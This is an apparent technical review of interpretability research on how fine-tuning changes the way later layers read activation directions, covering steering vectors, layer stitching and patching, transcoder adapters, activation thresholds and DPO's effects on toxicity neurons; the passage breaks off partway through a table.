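An attention head's behavior depends only on products of its weight matrices. If fine-tuning reversed the sign of both $W_Q$ and $W_K$, every attention score would stay the same, so comparing one of these matrices between two models can be misleading. Because the attention weights at each position sum to one, a stronger key response to $d$ shifts attention towards positions that contain $d$ and away from the others, and it has no effect if all positions contain $d$ equally.

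A small weight change can remove or reverse a reading. For $d$ of length one, the smallest change that removes the reading is $-(w \cdot d)\,d$, which has length $|w \cdot d|$. If the cosine between $w$ and $d$ is 0.05, this is 5% of the length of $w$. A larger change in the same direction reverses the reading.

Most directions affect many later components, and the total effect is, to first order, the sum of those components' contributions. Suppose one component raises a word's score by 3 and another lowers it by 2, for a total of $+1$. If fine-tuning halves the first contribution, the total becomes $-0.5$, although neither contribution has changed sign.

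### Directions that detect a property and suppress it

Negative total effects occur in real models. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B with five concepts, including truthfulness and refusal. For each concept, they computed a vector at the output of each attention head: the difference between the average activations on texts that show the concept and on texts that don't. They kept the heads where this vector separated the two groups well, steered each head separately at more than 40 positive and negative strengths, and scored the model's multiple-choice answers.

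All 15 combinations of model and concept had vectors that worked backwards. Adding the vector suppressed the concept, and subtracting it promoted it. One such vector in Qwen ranked a text with the wealth-seeking answer above a text without it 97% of the time. Yet steering more strongly along that vector made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

Torop and colleagues selected the three strongest cases in each combination, so this experiment shows that such vectors exist but not how common they are. A second experiment suggests that they are not rare. Inference-time intervention is a steering method that shifts many of the most discriminating heads at once, all towards the concept or all away from it. Torop and colleagues measured how steering each head moved later heads along their own concept vectors, and reversed the steering for heads where the average response was negative. This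 improved the method in 27 of 30 tests.

Across 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that better separation along the steering direction correlated with larger steering effects and with fewer texts on which steering backfired. This correlation allows for exceptions like those Torop and colleagues found.

Torop and colleagues treat the response of the later heads as a correlate of the reversal, not its explanation, so the weights responsible are unknown. They also worked within single models. Their results show that later layers can respond negatively to a direction that detects a property well, but not that fine-tuning can turn a positive response into a negative one. (At least one attention feature has reversed its effect after researchers mapped it into a different model, but a fitted map can add errors of its own.)

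### Post-training and the judgment of authorship

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock scored each text by the difference between the log-probabilities of the answers "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human), and summarised the scores as a sensitivity:

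$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

AUC is the share of AI-human text pairs in which the AI text gets the higher score, and $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. (The symbol $d'$ is standard in psychology and is unrelated to the direction $d$.) A $d'$ of 0 means chance performance, and a negative value means that the model tends to favour "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts. A general preference for one answer shifts all scores equally, so it leaves $d'$ unchanged.

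Linear probes two thirds of the way up the network separated the two classes well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers separated the classes much less well. The table gives the sensitivity of those answers before and after post-training, with the same plain prompt.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
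|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B (Think) | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

The mean change across the six models was $-0.34$, with a 95% interval from $-0.56$ to $-0.11$. It was $-0.29$ when two more wordings of the prompt were included. Individual results were much less stable, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three wordings. The measure also reflects graded preferences rather than the answers a user would see. In 23 of the 36 conditions in the table, the model would have given the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

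A negative $d'$ can arise without any later layer reversing the sign of its weight on a direction. Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chats. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the probes separated the chats with the wrong sign, at a $d'$ of about $-0.5$. The properties that mark AI text in a newspaper can mark human text in a chat, so a model that always relies on the same properties could do well on one corpus and below chance on another.

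Post-training did change the weight of particular text properties. In Gemma 3 12B, the correlation between word length and the preference for "AI" rose from $-0.04$ to $0.24$, and the correlation for adjectives rose from $-0.06$ to $0.27$. In these chats, however, the human messages contained more long words and adjectives than the AI messages. Text properties are correlated with one another, so this does not establish which of them caused the answers.

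Post-training also made the models respond more strongly when Laubrock told them what share of the texts came from an AI. For an ideal observer, raising this share from 20% to 80% shifts the log-odds by $\ln 16$, or 2.77 nats. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. The post-trained models' scores also varied more between texts, so part of the increase reflects more extreme log-odds in general.

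### Steering at the answer position

Laubrock also steered the models at the last position of the prompt, where they produce the answer. The steering direction was the difference between the average activations for AI texts and human texts. In 6 of 17 tests on authorship, steering along it moved the answer more than control directions did, each time the wrong way. A shift towards "AI" made the answer "human" more likely. In the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, a shift of two standard deviations moved the log-odds for the chats 7.38 nats the wrong way.

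This evidence is weaker than it appears. The model computes its answer from the activation that the researcher shifts. If the answer depends roughly linearly on that activation, shifting it from the average for human text to the average for AI text must reproduce the difference already seen in the answers. Laubrock therefore treats the steering results as a consistency check.

The six reversals are also weak evidence of what post-training changed, because they all come from post-trained models without a matching test in the base model. Laubrock tested both versions of only two models on authorship. In Apertus, the effect went from slightly positive (at most 0.35 nats) to about zero, and in OLMo 3 it stayed close to zero. None of these effects clearly exceeded the controls.

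### Early layers and the positions after the text

Stitching and patching were more informative. Laubrock used them on OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Both models' sensitivity on the textbook summaries fell during the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. The table shows the results of joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. Both models have 32 layers.

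| Model | Base | SFT | Base layers below, SFT above | SFT layers below, base above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (first 8 from base) | −0.50 (first 8 from SFT) |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (first 16 from base) | −0.48 (first 6 from SFT) |

The lower layers determined the result, so fine-tuning must have changed more than how the last layers read the stream. In finer steps, the change built up over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and 1 to 14 in OLMo 2. The result was less clear on the chats, where early base layers removed most or all of the effect of SFT, but the first 8 SFT layers did not produce it.

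Exchanging only some components showed that both attention and MLPs contribute. In the fine-tuned Apertus, restoring the base model's attention blocks in the first 8 layers raised $d'$ to 0.17, restoring the MLPs raised it to 0.18, and restoring both raised it to 0.59. In OLMo 2, the MLPs of the first 16 layers accounted for most of the change. These exchanges replace whole blocks, including the weights that write to the stream, so they don't isolate the weights that read from it.

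Laubrock then patched activations between the checkpoints at selected positions. At layer 16, replacing the stream at the tokens of the judged text changed almost nothing, but replacing it at the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference. Patching the base model's activations into the fine-tuned Apertus at these later positions raised it from $-0.04$ to $0.41$. The reverse patch lowered the base model from $0.43$ to $-0.42$.

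This is what one would expect if the change was in how the model reads the text's activations. The text can affect the answer only through later positions that attend to it. At layer 16, activations were interchangeable between the checkpoints at the text positions but not at the later positions that had read them. But those later positions had already attended to the recipient's own text activations in lower layers, so patching the text at layer 16 cannot undo any difference that arose earlier.

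Patching at 12 layers partly addressed this problem. In OLMo 2, the text's activations did not transfer the difference at any layer, which makes it the better example of changed reading. In Apertus, they transferred roughly a quarter to two thirds of it in the lower layers and nothing from layer 14 onward. In both models, the activations of the instruction before the text transferred part of the difference in the lower layers. This instruction names the two possible authors, so fine-tuning may have changed how the models represented the task before they reached the text.

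### Where the representation changed too

To compare the representations directly, Laubrock trained probes on one checkpoint and tested them on the other. At the text positions, the average loss in $d'$ was small, at most 0.15 at any depth. This is weak evidence for the newspaper and textbook corpora, because most of those probes were already at the maximum measurable score, where a small loss would not show. The chats were a better test, and the largest loss there was 0.16.

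At the last position, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network, so a direction that separated the two classes in one checkpoint separated them less well in the other. New probes trained on the post-trained model recovered much of the information, but in four of the six models they still did worse than in the base model on at least one corpus. For Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries, the drop was 0.90. Post-training thus moved the information at the last position and, in some models, also removed some of it. When a direction taken from that position performs poorly after transfer, the cause may be its geometry as well as the layers that read it.

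### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on another judgment. Laubrock asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on the base models separated true from false statements perfectly, which gives a $d'$ of 4.54, the maximum for this dataset. The Apertus base model's own answers had a $d'$ of $-0.88$, which SFT raised to 4.54. In OLMo 2, the $d'$ of the model's answers rose from 0.80 to 3.36. Both Gemma 3 models also improved greatly, although their base versions rarely put much probability on "True" or "False". The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the statements perfectly.

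The base models' errors may come from a direction that does not account for negation. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements and applied them to negated ones. In the base versions of both OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes had the wrong sign on the negated statements. They apparently detected whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". Probes trained the same way on the SFT checkpoints had the right sign. Laubrock did not test whether the base models' answers varied with this direction across statements.

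Stitching located the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16, in the middle of the network, but patching revealed two different mechanisms. In OLMo 2, Laubrock inserted the fine-tuned model's activations at the statement's tokens into layer 12 of the base model, which transferred 82% of the repair. Fine-tuning had changed the model's representation of the statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the new representation correctly. The result was similar (75%) when the statement came before the question, so the model could form this representation before it received the task.

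The results for Apertus fit changed reading better. The statement's activations transferred at most 23% of the repair, while activations at the positions after it transferred 96% by layer 10. Results for the Gemma 3 models were mixed. In the 4B model, the fine-tuned model's statement activations transferred at most 19% of the repair to the base model, but putting the base model's statement activations into the fine-tuned model removed almost all of the repair. In the 12B model, the instruction and question before the statement carried 90% of the repair at layer 16 of 48. In all four models, the positions after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onward.

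After SFT, steering along the direction from false to true statements moved the answers the right way in both OLMo 2 and Apertus, and by more than steering along the control directions did. In the base models, its effect did not differ from that of the controls. These results are consistent with a stronger readout after SFT, but the same caution applies as for authorship, because the tests also shifted the activation that produces the answer.

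### Training a new readout with 2,000 examples

So far, the training data was only a suspected cause. Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and a sample of Apertus's, and found many requests in both to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test the effect of authorship examples, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of German news articles. Some runs used correct labels, others used random ones, and a third group used judgments of the same articles' topics instead. The table gives the sensitivity of the resulting answers about authorship.

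| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels | Topic judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen articles like those in training | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on news and textbook texts, but made them worse than chance on the chats. A probe trained within the same fine-tuned model still separated the chats with a $d'$ of 1.32, so the model had the information but used it the wrong way in its answers.

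Laubrock traced this to what the model had learned about news. A probe trained on news in the original base model gave each chat a score, and these scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels. With random labels, the correlation was only 0.04. Classifiers that used only the words or characters of the same news articles predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. After controlling for either classifier, the probe's correlation was still about 0.6.

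This is the best evidence in the study that fine-tuning can attach an answer to information the base model already represents. Probes at the text positions transferred almost without loss in nearly every condition, so the representation of the texts had barely changed. But correct labels changed the directions at the last position considerably, and Laubrock could not establish which direction in the fine-tuned model the answer depended on. The experiment also doesn't explain why OLMo 2 lost sensitivity after its official SFT, since fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that loss.

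### Do changed edges mean changed reading?

Another way to compare a model before and after fine-tuning is to compare its circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for most of its performance on a task. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs. Each edge represents the contribution of one component's output to a later component's input.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on five kinds of mathematical task, such as addition and finding the next number in a sequence. They extracted a circuit at successive checkpoints and counted the nodes and edges added or removed since the previous checkpoint. As a share of the initial circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. This looks like strong support for the idea that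 later layers weight the same direction differently, since the components mostly stay the same while the connections between them change.

But the score that decides which edges belong to the circuit combines several things. For each edge, Wang and colleagues compute

$$\left|\,(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{T}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L\,\right|$$

where $e_{\text{clean}}$ is the activation on the original problem and $e_{\text{corr}}$ is the activation on an altered version, for example with a different operation. The second factor is the gradient of the loss $L$, averaged over $m = 5$ steps between the two activations. The first factor depends on what the earlier component writes. The gradient depends on how the later component reads it, but also on everything that happens between that component and the output.

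An edge can therefore enter the circuit because the earlier component writes something new, the later one reads the earlier one's output differently, or a third component further up has changed. It can also drop out without changing, because Wang and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring 5% of edges and other edges may now score higher. Even the ratio of two to three is hard to interpret. If a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, it can lose nine of ten edges and still count as unchanged.

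The edge changes help locate the layers where training matters. When Wang and colleagues gave more trainable parameters to the five layers where edges had changed most, accuracy on the sequence task rose to 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they chose the five layers at random. To show that a later component responds differently to the same output from an earlier one, one would have to keep that output fixed and measure the later component's response before and after fine-tuning.

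### Transcoder adapters

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, make this kind of comparison for MLPs. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict what an MLP outputs from what goes in. A transcoder adapter learns only the difference between two MLPs on the same input $x$:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{target}}(x)$$

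The adapter $T$ has 8,192 features in each layer. The input is the same on both sides, so $T(x)$ cannot simply reflect a change in the activations that reach the MLP. An adapter feature that reads a direction the base model already had describes a new response to that direction.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model made from it. They first built a hybrid with the reasoning model's attention and embeddings but the base model's MLPs. Its most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time, and it showed little sign of extended reasoning. Adding the adapters reduced the disagreement to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features were active, and typically recovered 50 to 90% of the gain in benchmark accuracy.

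During training, Hu and colleagues not only matched the two models' activations but also fed each model's activations through the remaining layers of the other and penalised the difference in the final predictions. When they left this penalty out, the activations still matched closely, but predictions became much worse when they combined layers from the two models, so a close match was not enough for the other model's layers to use the activations correctly.

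Only about 8% of the adapter features appeared to relate to reasoning. Far more concerned general language or technical subjects. The reasoning model often writes "Wait" and reconsiders its answer, a habit the researchers traced to 5,623 features, or 2.4% of the total. Most of these promote words of hesitation, and the rest are active on the prompt's formatting tokens. Removing both groups cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved response length, without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

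The features that promote hesitation depended on few other adapter features and seemed to rely mostly on what the base model already computes, which fits earlier evidence of a backtracking direction in base models. But Hu and colleagues point out that the texts on which a feature is active show only when the new computation happens. Those texts don't show whether the direction the feature reads existed before fine-tuning.

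The method is also limited because $T(x)$ combines changes in an MLP's input weights with changes in its output weights, so a neuron that reads the same direction as before but writes something new still appears as a difference. The adapters don't explain changes in attention or embeddings, which the hybrid takes from the reasoning model. Hu and colleagues studied only one pair of models, and the reasoning model had learned from another model's transcripts.

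### Testing for a changed readout

A changed readout predicts a particular experimental result. Let $E(h, U)$ be the change in output when a researcher adds $a\,d$ to the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and runs the layers $U$ above it. If later layers in models A and B read $d$ differently, then

$$E(h, U_A) \neq E(h, U_B)$$

for the same $h$. Swapping the later components changes the effect of the direction while the activations at the chosen layer stay fixed. Keeping $U$ and replacing $h_A$ with $h_B$ tests the other possibility, that the same layers respond differently because the activations have moved.

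Laubrock's stitching experiments come close to this test, but they measure the models' ordinary answers rather than their response to an added direction. Stitched models can also behave unlike either parent. When Laubrock put only the first fine-tuned layer of Apertus under the base model's upper layers, $d'$ was 0.73, higher than in either the base model (0.43) or the fine-tuned model ($-0.04$). Such hybrids stayed close to their parents on a control task that SFT had hardly affected. But the models did well on that task, whereas their authorship judgments were near chance, where small disturbances can more easily reorder the texts.

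Changes in the early layers cause a further problem. Suppose a researcher keeps the base model's activations at layer 8 of Apertus, swaps in the fine-tuned layers above, and finds that sensitivity on the textbook summaries doesn't fall. The test then shows no harmful change in the readout. But attention heads in layers 1 to 8 have already carried information from the text to later positions, and a change in those heads would also change how the text is read. Starting the swap at an earlier layer would include more of these heads, but also more of the weights that write the text's own representation, and those weights changed in Apertus too.

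To separate the two, a researcher must control positions as well as layers. For example, they could hold the text's activations fixed at every layer and change only the weights that act at later positions. Laubrock notes that swapping a negated statement's activations at all layers up to a given depth would separate a changed statement from a changed reading of it, but did not run this experiment.

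## Thresholds that turn a small shift into a change of effect

Because the Jacobian $J(h)$ depends on the activation, a direction's effect can change even if the direction and the weights that read it do not. Near a threshold, the change can be abrupt. If training elsewhere in the model moves a component's input across the threshold, the same direction at the same strength can lose its effect or gain a new one.

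### A neuron with a threshold

Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. On one text, its input is 1.2 in model A but 0.9 in model B, because fine-tuning moved the activation slightly. The neuron's weights are the same in both models, and adding one unit of a direction $d$ raises its input by 1.

| Amount of $d$ added | Output of A | Output of B | Change in A | Change in B |
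|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | | |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

B appears not to use the direction at all with the smaller addition, but shows 80% of A's effect with the larger one. Removing the direction can mislead in the same way. If $d$ supplies 0.1 of the input in both models, removing it lowers A's output by 0.1 and leaves B's at zero.

Measures of fit would hardly register the shift. If the neuron's input weights have length one, moving the activation by 0.3 is enough to lower the input by 0.3. For an activation of length 30 and a shift at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new activations is

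$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{30^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.99995$$

Averaging over many texts hides the threshold. Suppose the neuron's input is normally distributed across texts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a mean of 1.2 in A and 0.9 in B. The neuron is then active on 75% of texts in A and 37% in B, so the average effect of a very small addition falls by about half. Halving the neuron's weight on $d$, instead of shifting its input, would give almost the same average.

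### Activation functions, attention and normalisation

Neurons in real models have softer thresholds. GPT-2's neurons use GeLU, which multiplies the input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. The slope of this function determines how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. It is 1.08 at an input of 1, 0.5 at 0 and $-0.08$ at $-1$. A neuron whose input moves from 1 to $-1$ therefore responds much less to a small change, and in the opposite direction.

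Many recent models, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream:

$$m = \sigma(g \cdot x)\,(w \cdot x)$$

When the first factor, the gate, is near zero, the neuron hardly responds to a direction that only $w$ reads. The effect of a direction that only $g$ reads is proportional to $w \cdot x$, so it reverses if $w \cdot x$ changes sign, even if $w \cdot x$ only moves from 0.1 to $-0.1$.

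In attention, the nonlinearity is the softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to one. For a head that chooses between two positions, the weight on the first is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between their scores. The slope of this weight with respect to $s$ is 0.25 at $s = 0$ but only about 0.018 at $s = 4$, where the first position gets 98% of the attention. If fine-tuning moves $s$ from 0 to 4, adding a small amount of a direction that affects the head's keys changes the attention weights less than a tenth as much as before.

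Normalisation has no threshold, but it also makes an effect depend on the rest of the stream. It divides the stream by a measure of its size, so if the stream's length grows from 30 to 40, a small addition has three quarters of its former effect. The effect of very large additions levels off. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as the strength of a steering vector grows without limit, the next-token scores approach those that the output layer gives to the normalised steering vector alone. In that limit, neither the prompt nor the layers in between affect the scores. Two models with the same output layer would therefore respond alike to extreme steering even if their middle layers use the direction quite differently.

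### Plateaus in activation space

Experiments suggest that whole models often have thresholds too, although the thousands of soft thresholds in their components could have averaged out. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small in random directions. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Artificial activations drawn at random had no such plateau around them.

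Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found a similar pattern in OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer, moved from one to the other in small steps, and ran the remaining layers at each step. For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed close to the first prompt's output, changed sharply near the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. The change was almost linear in untrained models and became sharper with training and model size.

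Such a boundary involves many neurons rather than one. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between two prompts, on a path that seemed to cross only one boundary. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its MLPs. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant along the path, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also persisted in a version of the model without normalisation, and each further layer made them flatter.

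Plateaus should make many transferred directions more robust, because later layers suppress small shifts. A cosine of 0.96 between the activations of two models is an angle of 16°, well within the 40° shift that had little effect on GPT-2 Small. But the 40° figure applies to random directions, and fine-tuning doesn't move activations at random. Heimersheim and Mendel first reported that movement towards another real activation had a larger effect than random movement. They later became less confident in this result, because Daniel Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* had found that a better choice of random directions might explain much of the difference.

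Steering seems to work partly by moving activations across these boundaries. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) measured where a block of layers stretches activation space and where it compresses it into regions the paper calls basins. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into different basins along the refusal direction. Moving only the first response token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

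Their quantitative test used a vector that steers Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. For each token, they chose the strength that would move the activation to the bottom of the next basin. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, this gave 77.9% Chinese predictions and 6.6% non-Chinese ones, compared with 74.8% and 8.2% for the best fixed strength (the rest belonged to no particular language). The location of the basin therefore helps predict how much steering a text needs, although a well-chosen fixed strength works nearly as well.

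These studies examine one model at a time. They show that language models have thresholds and that steering can move activations across them. Finding evidence that fine-tuning does the same requires comparing a model before and after training.

### Toxicity before and after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made such a comparison for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

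Before DPO training, Lee and colleagues had identified MLP neurons whose output weights promote toxic words. DPO barely changed these weights, and every parameter vector in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons became less active. They concluded that DPO made many small weight changes in earlier layers, which add up to an offset that moves the residual stream out of the regions where those neurons fire.

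To check this, they multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, while general language quality hardly changed. This shows that the toxic neurons still worked after DPO, but it is weaker evidence that a threshold explains the reduction, because enough amplification might restore toxicity regardless of what had reduced it. In the paper's formula, which omits bias terms, a neuron with input weights $k$ is active when $k \cdot x$ is positive. Multiplying $k$ by ten can't change the sign of $k \cdot x$, so the neuron responds more strongly to inputs that already activated it, but no new inputs activate it. GPT-2's neurons do have biases, so in practice the boundary may also have moved.

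A readout can change even when the cosine is above 0.99. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine can differ by up to 14% of their length, which is enough to remove a weak reading.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej, Andrew Lee and colleagues then measured how much of the reduction the toxic neurons explain. They trained four models with DPO. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO and left everything else unchanged. They used a different toxicity classifier, so their GPT-2 scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

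| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The rest of the reduction is spread across the network. Yang and colleagues found that 52% to 58% of all neurons contributed less along the toxicity probe after DPO. They sorted these neurons into four groups by whether their output weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were originally positive or negative. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models.

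There are four groups simply because they are defined by two yes-or-no properties. It's also unsurprising that this patch can outperform DPO, since it leaves out the neurons whose changes increased toxicity. The more important result is that the obviously toxic neurons explain little of the reduction in toxicity.

Part of the threshold account still holds. In all four models, the neurons' output weights barely changed, while their activations did, and in GPT-2 the toxic neurons account for about a quarter of the effect. A broader count includes every neuron that promoted toxicity with a positive activation and did so less after DPO. Yang and colleagues' scores imply that patching all of these neurons reproduces 41% of the reduction in GPT-2, but only 2% to 7% in the other models. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that DPO works mainly by keeping a few toxic neurons below their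 thresholds.

Small movements along smooth activation functions seem to matter more. With GeLU and similar functions, a neuron with a negative input can still contribute because it can keep a small negative output. In GPT-2, 87% of neurons had negative average activations, and these made up 90% of the neurons that reduced toxicity.

In the three larger models, about half of all neurons had negative activations. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the smooth activation functions, but these models have gated MLPs, where an activation is negative whenever its two factors have opposite signs. The sign therefore doesn't show whether the gate is open or how many neurons crossed a threshold.

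### Latents that switch on or off in Gemma 3

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* appears to show many more crossings in Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. It applied the same SAEs before and after training on four tasks, and compared both the raw activations and the SAE latents. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at the end of training, for the largest dictionary (262,144 latents).

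| Training task | Layer 7, raw / latents | Layer 13, raw / latents | Layer 22, raw / latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

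The raw cosine never fell below 0.96, yet at layer 22 the latent cosine fell as low as 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the same task and layer.) Tool calling changed the latents least, but it had only 50 training examples, versus 2,000 for each of the others.

Some of this gap can arise without a threshold. At a cosine of 0.96, two activations of equal length still differ by 28% of that length, and when a few large features dominate, changes in small ones barely affect the cosine. The SAE adds thresholds because its latents use a JumpReLU. With a threshold of 1, lowering the input from 1.01 to 0.99 drops the output from 1.01 to zero. The activation functions in Gemma's own MLPs have no such jumps.

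To find out which latents training disrupts, the paper moved the original activations by one standard deviation along each of the main directions in which training had shifted them, and counted a flip whenever a latent switched between zero and a positive value. Each flip crosses an SAE threshold by definition. The experiment didn't measure the language model's response, so it can't show whether the flips also cross any of the model's own thresholds.

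Two findings give some reason to doubt that the two kinds of threshold coincide. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from SAE latents and found that these lack the plateaus that surround real activations. Lee and Heimersheim found that the effect of SAE directions on GPT-2's output depends on the SAE's sparsity, which the researcher chooses. Both results come from GPT-2, and Janiak and colleagues named Gemma as an exception to their findings on stable regions, so neither result establishes whether the thresholds coincide in Gemma 3.

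The paper also reports that training on refusals, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers more than late ones, with 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But its method selects the ten most frequently flipped features for each unusually disruptive direction, so these counts mean only that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

To test this directly, a researcher could start with a latent just below its threshold in the fine-tuned model, add the latent's decoder direction in small steps, and record the model's output at each step. If the output begins to change where the latent switches on, the SAE's threshold matches one in the model. If the output changes smoothly through that point, the flip exists only in the SAE's description of the model.

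### Steering at many strengths

Varying the strength also helps to determine why a direction has become less effective. Steering a behaviour usually produces an S-shaped curve. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) explains this by treating steering as a constant shift in the log-odds of a concept. If $b$ is the log-odds without steering and $c$ is the shift per unit of strength $\alpha$, the probability of the behaviour is

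$$p(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + c\,\alpha)}}$$

The change in probability then depends on the starting point. With $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, steering raises the log-odds by 2 both in a model with $b = 0$ and in one with $b = -4$, but the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 in the first and only from 0.02 to 0.12 in the second.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a similar curve for a simplified model, and their tests on eleven language models mostly agree with it. But the probability of most individual words related to the concept rises, peaks and then falls as a few words take most of the probability, and where it peaks depends on the prompt. A behaviour can also appear only at moderate strengths, as backtracking does in some reasoning models, so a test at a single badly chosen strength can miss it.

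Pharmacologists describe such curves with two quantities. Potency concerns the dose needed for half the maximum effect, called the EC50, and a lower EC50 means higher potency. Efficacy is the maximum effect itself. The table shows why one dose can't separate them. It uses the curve

$$R(\alpha) = R_{max}\,\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + \text{EC}_{50}^2}$$

| Strength | Original (EC50 10, maximum 1) | Lower potency (EC50 20, maximum 1) | Lower efficacy (EC50 10, maximum 0.5) |
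|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
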